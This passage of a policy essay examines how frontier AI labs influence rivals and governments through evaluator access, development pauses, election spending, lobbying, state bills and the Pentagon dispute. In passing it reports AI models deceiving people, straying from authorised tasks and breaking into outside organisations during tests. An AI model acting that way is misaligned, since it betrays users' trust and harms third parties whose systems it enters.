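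Anthropic seems to have softened its position by 8 October, and a week later it announced its terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic is creating three levels of access and that only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms of one of these agreements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares all four.

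| Evaluator | Lab | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most systems that Anthropic's risk-assessment staff use, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
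| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not stated |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
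| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

By these terms, Anthropic has kept most of its promise to one evaluator, but OpenAI has not kept the promise Altman made. Mowshowitz approves of the four evaluators and the work, but notes that the engagements are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.

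Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think it has retreated from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements and asking colleagues why, when Altman had already promised employee-like access. "Nobody had a good answer", he wrote. The three have a grievance, because OpenAI dismissed them over how they had shared information with outside evaluators, but the published terms support their view.

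OpenAI may have been meeting an obligation weaker than Altman's pledge. In late September the leading US labs signed a White House accord that includes independent assessment, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its four agreements to that accord. OpenAI did not mention the pledge. California had also sued the company that week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Given these pressures, OpenAI would probably have hosted some evaluators by the end of 2026 even without Amodei's essay. Anthropic's influence is therefore limited to what the pledge added. That may include access to training checkpoints and staff, which the accord does not spell out, but not the full access Altman promised.

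The evaluators deserve some of the credit. In September they published minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that labs allow private staff interviews and disclose any limits on access. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it chose its terms, and an open quarrel with METR would have been embarrassing, so METR probably had more bargaining power than one would expect from its budget.

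It is unclear how freely evaluators will use their new rights. METR and Redwood said that when writing about Hugging Face, they worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

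### Which lab slowed first

Embedded evaluators can make it possible to verify a slowdown, but they don't slow development themselves. The labs' own delays in 2026 show whether Anthropic's example affected how fast they moved.

| Date (2026) | Lab | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra's possible hacking ability |
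| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| 28 September (date of report) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 26 October (date of filing) | Anthropic | Pretraining of a new base model, by more than a month | Protecting the model from theft |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The same pretraining, by at least six weeks, plus a 14-day wait before new models help to build successors | Security and alignment |

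OpenAI was already discussing how to match the pace of its work to its safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, almost a month before Amodei's essay. The company gave the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as its reasons. The dates of the September pause are not public, so it may have begun before or after the essay.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the most expensive case of restraint by a rival. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the model's October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released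 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision cost it several weeks of sales from a flagship model.

That decision came 16 days after Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei, which may have made it harder to release a model with known faults. But OpenAI's stated reason was specific to the model, and the company was already facing a Senate inquiry over its earlier rogue agents, which gave it strong reason to worry about further incidents. The Hugging Face attack explains more of the year's delays than any rival's example does. It also affected several companies at once. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests and later found a fourth, while Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI reported similar incidents. Amodei wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the attack had happened to it.

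If one lab led the other to slow its development, it was more likely OpenAI. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos months earlier, but it delayed pretraining only after OpenAI's pauses.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming what Anthropic delayed. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to confirm the dates, if they ask and are free to report them.

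The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finishes a model that advances the frontier about that often, and each one makes capabilities research 10 per cent faster than the last, a 14-day wait would remove that gain for 29 per cent of the time and slow the research by about 3 per cent on average. Rivals could copy such a rule without slowing their own research much. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies.

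No rival appears to have slowed down in response by 5 December. OpenAI published a statement a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Its main proposal, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), is that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI asked other labs to make the same commitment but announced no new delay. Five days is a short time, and a lab might slow down without announcing it. But the race to the top would have to work through rivals who knew what Anthropic had done, and at least one had replied to it.

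### Free to slow down

David Sacks, who by September 2026 chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the labs never needed anyone's cooperation to slow down. The day after the first essay, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier, with a lead that by their own account is growing, so they can slow the frontier by slowing themselves, without an antitrust exemption or a new regulator. He also expected them to profit from restraint, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge liability claims. If they refused to slow down until they got the rules they wanted, he would take it as proof of regulatory capture.

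In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued that one lab's pause would change who leads the field without giving society more time to deliberate. They said a credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop on the same conditions and check on each other. They warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that carried on secretly might take the lead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a similar case from experience, writing that their September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

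Sacks is right that a lab can slow down without permission, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so within three months of his post. Competition limits how long a lab can keep this up. A lab four months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be two and a half months ahead, but a lab level with its rival falls behind immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic were close to level in late 2026, so each had reason to fear falling behind if it stopped alone. If both stopped, they could wait until Google or a Chinese lab caught up. Sacks accepts that China is unlikely to join an agreement, which limits how much time his own proposal could gain.

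His advice also runs into the antitrust problem he dismisses. In the post that Townhall reproduces, he suggests that the two labs could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but that kind of agreement would need an antitrust waiver. Each lab can stop on its own without a waiver, but it can't promise the other that it will stop without antitrust risk.

Anthropic's answer to Sacks undercuts its theory of a race to the top. If rivals reliably matched a leading lab's restraint, one lab's pause would do much more than change who leads. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply. His position is consistent if the race to the top works for practices that require little sacrifice or attract recruits, and fails when a practice means giving up the lead. The five episodes mostly fit that reading. Rivals adopted frameworks and, in part, evaluators. They did not copy the restricted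 release of Mythos, and they slowed down mainly when their own models alarmed them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the labs' temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Investors have not yet punished a lab for delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning its postponement made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the security work by January, and a longer delay would test investors' patience more.

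## Does lab money move law and government?

Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company slow down. If he is right, a lab's money matters most where it can change what governments do. Labs and the people behind them fund election campaigns, lobby officials over particular bills, and meet presidents and ministers. Campaigns cost far more than lobbying. Two rival networks backed by AI money spent at least $117 million on the 2026 congressional elections, while Anthropic spent less on federal lobbying in the first nine months of that year than METR spent in total in 2024. A meeting costs almost nothing, but governments offer meetings mainly to the largest companies.

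### Election money

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Public First wants stricter oversight, and Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that would override state laws. The last two rows of the table are derived from NDTV Profit's figures on each network's spending and its candidates' results.

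| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Success rate | 59 per cent | 85 per cent, or 90 per cent if it won both uncalled races |
| Spending per winner | $6.3 million | $1.3 million |

Leading the Future spent about a fifth as much per winner, but that doesn't show it was more effective, because a network can raise its success rate by backing people who would win anyway. Suppose 40 of 48 candidates are in safe seats, where each has a 97 per cent chance of winning whatever anyone spends, and the other eight have even chances. About 43 would be expected to win with no help, so a network that backed all 48 and saw 41 win might have changed nothing.

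Leading the Future seems to have chosen this way. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its biggest bet on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

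Party explains the results better than AI money does. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First did better with its Democrats than with its Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent a little over $1 million opposing two candidates, and both lost, but that record doesn't show that it is the most powerful of the three.

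Helping a candidate win doesn't secure their support either. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes Leading the Future's plan to run advertisements on issues that voters care about, such as immigration, without necessarily mentioning AI. Voters persuaded by those advertisements were not telling the winner what to do about AI. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

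Money is more likely to matter in primaries, where few people vote and many don't know the candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Their most plausible success was in the primary of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. She won narrowly with more than $1.6 million of help from a Public First committee (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). That money could have made the difference, although as a sitting member of Congress she would have had other advantages.

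Most of this money came from people who run AI companies or invest in them, not from the labs' own accounts. Brockman and his wife are among Leading the Future's largest donors, along with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Brockman gave his own money, though he presumably owes much of his fortune to OpenAI. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic itself has given about $40 million to an associated non-profit, half of what that group had raised when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge reports that Anthropic ruled out spending its gift on elections. That condition has a limited effect, because the group can use the gift for its other work and put more of its other donors' money into campaigns.

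Meta planned to spend $65 million of company money on state-level contests. Musk spent far more, over $445 million on the whole election. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of that went into Texas, where his Senate candidate lost.

### The Bores primary

The two networks spent on opposite sides of the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, and he finished second.

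Nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed away, so the money may still have made a difference. Attack advertisements might have cost him six points, for example, and Public First's support might have won back five. Each network would then have had a large effect, even though their combined $23 million moved the result by only one point.

Even if the attacks decided the race, they achieved little in Congress, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have hoped to frighten other legislators instead. The crypto industry similarly built a large fund in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed it and reward those who might help. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. One could test whether this deters legislators by counting how many sponsor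 such bills in 2027, although the Democratic victories will make the count hard to interpret.

Leading the Future also lost support. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear those voters more than the industry's spending.

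### Lobbying budgets

Lobbying is much cheaper. Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its lobbying spending has since passed OpenAI's, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives figures for the latest quarter. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* gives recent figures for Google and Microsoft.

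| Company | July to September 2023 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $50,000 | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | Not stated | $1.53 million |
| Nvidia | Not stated | $2.15 million |
| Google | $3 million | Usually more than $3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | At least $2 million |

Nvidia reports under a different accounting rule from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which brings its nine-month total to $5.64 million. Its third-quarter lobbying was about one eight-thousandth of its costs. A lab can afford this without raising billions, though officials may listen more closely to a lobbyist whose employer has raised that much.

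Public First outspent its rival in the midterms, contrary to Brendan Steinhauser's claim to Infobae that all the money is on the side of having no regulation. Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, is closer to the truth about lobbying, where Google, Microsoft and Nvidia each have budgets at least as large as Anthropic's. But even there, Anthropic often asks for rules that its rivals don't want.

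### Bills in California and New York

The first big test was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and could have faced legal claims for a catastrophe if they had not taken reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

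Anthropic's influence on the bill's text is easy to trace, since the company requested changes in a letter and legislators then made them. The veto kept those changes from affecting any company.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a lighter bill, SB 53, on that idea, with support from small non-profits such as Encode. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, five days before it passed the legislature. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

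| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google and Meta | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Judged the amended bill probably worth its costs | Opposed | Opposed | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed it shortly before passage | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Trade groups they belong to opposed it | Became law |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Criticised the first version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | No prominent position | Became law after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it |
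| Federal bar on state AI laws (2025 and 2026) | Opposed the 2025 version | Wanted one national standard | Wanted one national standard | Not enacted |

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with "helping to pass" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The timing limits how much credit it can take. In California, academics had recommended SB 53's approach and a legislator had written the bill before Anthropic endorsed it, though the endorsement may have reassured Newsom that a leading company could accept the law. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 while Jack Clark of Anthropic was publicly criticising it as too broad. Before Hochul signed it, Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) wrote in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill would prohibit the release of "high-risk models". The final law dropped that ban and followed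 SB 53 closely.

Anthropic probably had more influence on these laws through its practices than through its lobbyists. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks like the one Anthropic introduced in 2023. Legislators could require this without much fear of driving the leading labs away, because those labs were already doing it. But METR had developed the idea on a small budget, and the law requires little of companies that had already adopted such frameworks.

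Parts of SB 53 also appear in a federal draft bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Like SB 53, the draft applies to "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in revenue, requires each to publish a "frontier AI framework", and defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Copied wording is the clearest evidence that one law influenced another, and this wording traces back to Wiener, his academic advisers and non-profits with budgets far smaller than a lab's.

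### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption would bar states from making their own AI laws. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have all argued for a single national standard, and a non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future announced $10 million of advertising for it. The president has supported preemption since 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that two attempts to add preemption to unrelated legislation have failed. Amodei had campaigned publicly against the ban, but his opposition cannot have been decisive when the margin was 98 votes. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had also opposed it.

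Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three measures, none of them a statute: a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a March 2026 White House framework, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July.

A lawsuit may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI law. xAI and the Justice Department sued the state over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one. According to the privacy group EPIC, the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A lawsuit costs far less than an election, so xAI may have gained more influence from its suit than Musk did from the $445 million he spent on elections. But Colorado's governor had misgivings when he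 signed the original law, and the state had already delayed it, so it might have weakened the law anyway.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. After the election, Trahan began rewriting it so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Leading the Future had spent more than a year trying to elect people who wanted federal law to override stronger state laws too.

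The record on both sides fits the view that money is better at stopping laws than at passing them. The companies that opposed SB 1047 needed to persuade only one governor, while those that wanted federal preemption needed a bill to pass both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. They have not found the coalition to do that.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

Mistral, a French lab, is the best evidence that a company can help change a major law without much capital. Three former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in April 2023, and it raised €105 million that June, less than Anthropic had raised in its first round. That autumn, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products run.

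In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead, and the negotiations nearly broke down. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, was lobbying his old colleagues. The final deal in December kept binding duties but lightened them in ways that suited Mistral. Open-source models were exempt from some requirements, and the heaviest duties applied automatically only above 10^25 training operations, more than Mistral had used for any model it had released.

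Mistral's link to the French government is unusually clear, but other people were pushing in the same direction. Germany had its own start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha. American companies had lobbied against strict rules for much longer, and President Macron wanted a European competitor to them whether or not O contacted him. Mistral probably strengthened a position France would have leaned towards anyway. The rules are binding, so Mistral did not get what the three governments had asked for.

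Mistral's advantage was being French. A government with one national champion will listen to it at almost any size, whereas an American start-up with €105 million is one of hundreds. Mistral also wanted lighter rules for itself, which a government can grant without imposing obligations on anyone. A small lab seeking stricter rules for its rivals would have had more difficulty. In February 2024, with the law almost final, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some of the legislators who had accepted the case for protecting an independent European company.

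### Who gets into the room

In Washington, size seems to matter more. In August 2026 the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy that the government did not publish the rules. That summer, G7 leaders also had frontier AI executives join them at their table in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A company has to be at the frontier to get these invitations, and that takes capital.

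But capital doesn't make a government friendly. Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology* describes a White House dinner in September 2025 at which Altman and other technology executives praised Trump while Amodei stayed in California. Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei went to Washington three months later to repair the relationship. By mid-2026 the company's value had risen more than fivefold, but the administration had banned federal agencies from using its products.

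Nvidia got further with a similar lobbying budget of $6 million in 2025, probably a few million more than Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied him for months to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, while Amodei argued for tighter controls. In December 2025 the administration sided with Huang. His friendship with the president probably explains more of this than the extra spending does, although Trump also had his own reasons to want the sales.

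Even so, the victory may not last. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. After a scandal in November over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which makes access to the president less useful.

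### The White House accord

In June 2026 Amodei called for stricter federal law. He had previously favoured making companies disclose their safety practices, arguing that nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argued that the risks were now clear and that government should regulate frontier models roughly as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. He also wanted safeguards against officials using this power to reward or punish companies for political reasons, which Anthropic already had reason to fear.

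In September he went further and called for a slowdown, which Trump rejected within a day. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes Trump blaming "negative forces" for the warnings and later writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By 14 September Trump was calling the concerns a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Yet on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Brockman for OpenAI, and no small lab signed.

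Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the companies agreed to do.

| What Amodei had asked for | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| Compulsory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders | An external auditor or evaluator checks whether a company's own controls work |
| Government power to block a dangerous release | No equivalent |
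| Prompt reporting of safety incidents | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| Security standards to protect models from theft | Controls to stop models hacking other people's systems |
| Common standards across companies, and negotiations with China | Regular meetings to agree standards, with nothing on China |
| A slower pace of development | No equivalent |

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. OpenAI had been lobbying for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. The accord gives the companies a reason to meet, but it cannot change antitrust law. Its audit provisions are much weaker than those in the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, which specified licensed auditors, a six-month timetable and fines.

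The result looks more like what the House speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted than what Amodei wanted. On 13 September Johnson had opposed a moratorium and said technology companies should take the lead on safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that he also called for a meeting with industry leaders to agree on safeguards, which is close to what happened.

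The labs may still have influenced Trump a little. In two weeks he went from dismissing guardrails to signing a document that listed some and left open making them law. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and those accidents probably helped as much as the labs' arguments. An election was also five weeks away. The companies gave up little, because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host outside evaluators more than two weeks earlier.

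### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest case of a government overruling a rich lab. The facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

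On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude, or he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

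Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that, the day after the formal designation, a senior official had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The law in her case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

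On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the government, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. The law at issue covers manipulation by "any person". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive.

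Anthropic's wealth let it hold its position. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue, so it could afford to lose the work and fight two lawsuits. The wider ban was a bigger threat, and Anthropic told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A small lab might not have survived such a fight, though the Pentagon would probably not have been relying on its model.

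Having a frontier model also preserved some access to the government. In April, while the ban was in place, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Claude Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. The government wanted the technology enough to make an exception, but it still did not accept the two restrictions.

Anthropic's rivals did not follow its example either. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

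The appeals court's reasoning may discourage other labs from trying. If training a model to refuse a task can count as manipulation, any company that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to remove refusals that officials dislike, even those it added for safety. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government asked the judges on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

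## How much control labs keep after taking the money

Capital buys a lab influence only if the lab can still decide how to use the money. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Reuters reported that some of its investors urged it to settle, but none had the votes to overrule Amodei. Labs that have raised billions of dollars often keep this kind of legal control, but the people who supply their money, chips and labour can still make some decisions too damaging to take.

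| Source of the hold | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Shareholders choose directors and approve major changes | Google owns all of DeepMind |
| A board seat | A director helps to decide who runs the lab | Open Philanthropy at OpenAI |
| Contract rights | An investor pays in full only if the lab meets a condition | SoftBank and OpenAI's restructuring |
| Fixed commitments | The lab must pay for compute whatever it earns | Anthropic's long-term contracts |
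| Reliance on a supplier | The supplier can end a contract, or back a rival | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Staff who own shares | Employees lose money if the lab's value falls, and they can leave | OpenAI in November 2023 |

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders had a weaker position than those of any other lab because they sold the whole company, to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They negotiated conditions, including an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. They then spent years asking for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. One option was a form that non-profit groups use. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

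DeepMind had little to bargain with. It was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and its income came from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to DeepMind's 2019 accounts, Alphabet also waived a £1.1 billion debt. An independent DeepMind would have had to replace that money or persuade Google to keep paying for a lab it no longer controlled.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put Hassabis in charge of both, so he probably has more say over Google's AI now than when he ran a semi-independent lab. But the conditions of the sale have not lasted. Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board, and in February 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

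### Donors to a small OpenAI

Staying small does not free a lab from its funders, and a lab with three or four donors can be more exposed to one of them than a lab with hundreds of investors. Musk gave about a third of the donations to OpenAI's non-profit. In 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, he wanted control of it. OpenAI says he withheld funding during the talks and another donor had to cover salaries. He left in 2018 after his co-founders declined his proposal to take over, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

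Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, got a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 with a grant of $30 million over three years. The grant was about 22 per cent of all the money the non-profit received. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money, because its co-founder Holden Karnofsky could influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

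The results are hard to judge. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, but there is no public evidence that he changed its terms. He left in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board later that year. In November 2023 she was one of four directors, out of six, who voted to dismiss Altman. The vote would have been tied if an Altman supporter had held her seat.

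If Open Philanthropy's grant helped Toner reach the board, it contributed to the boldest attempt at oversight by any lab's directors. But she did not represent Open Philanthropy, and the attempt failed within a week. Toner later said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so having a board seat did not guarantee knowing what the company was doing.

### Microsoft, the staff and the 2023 board crisis

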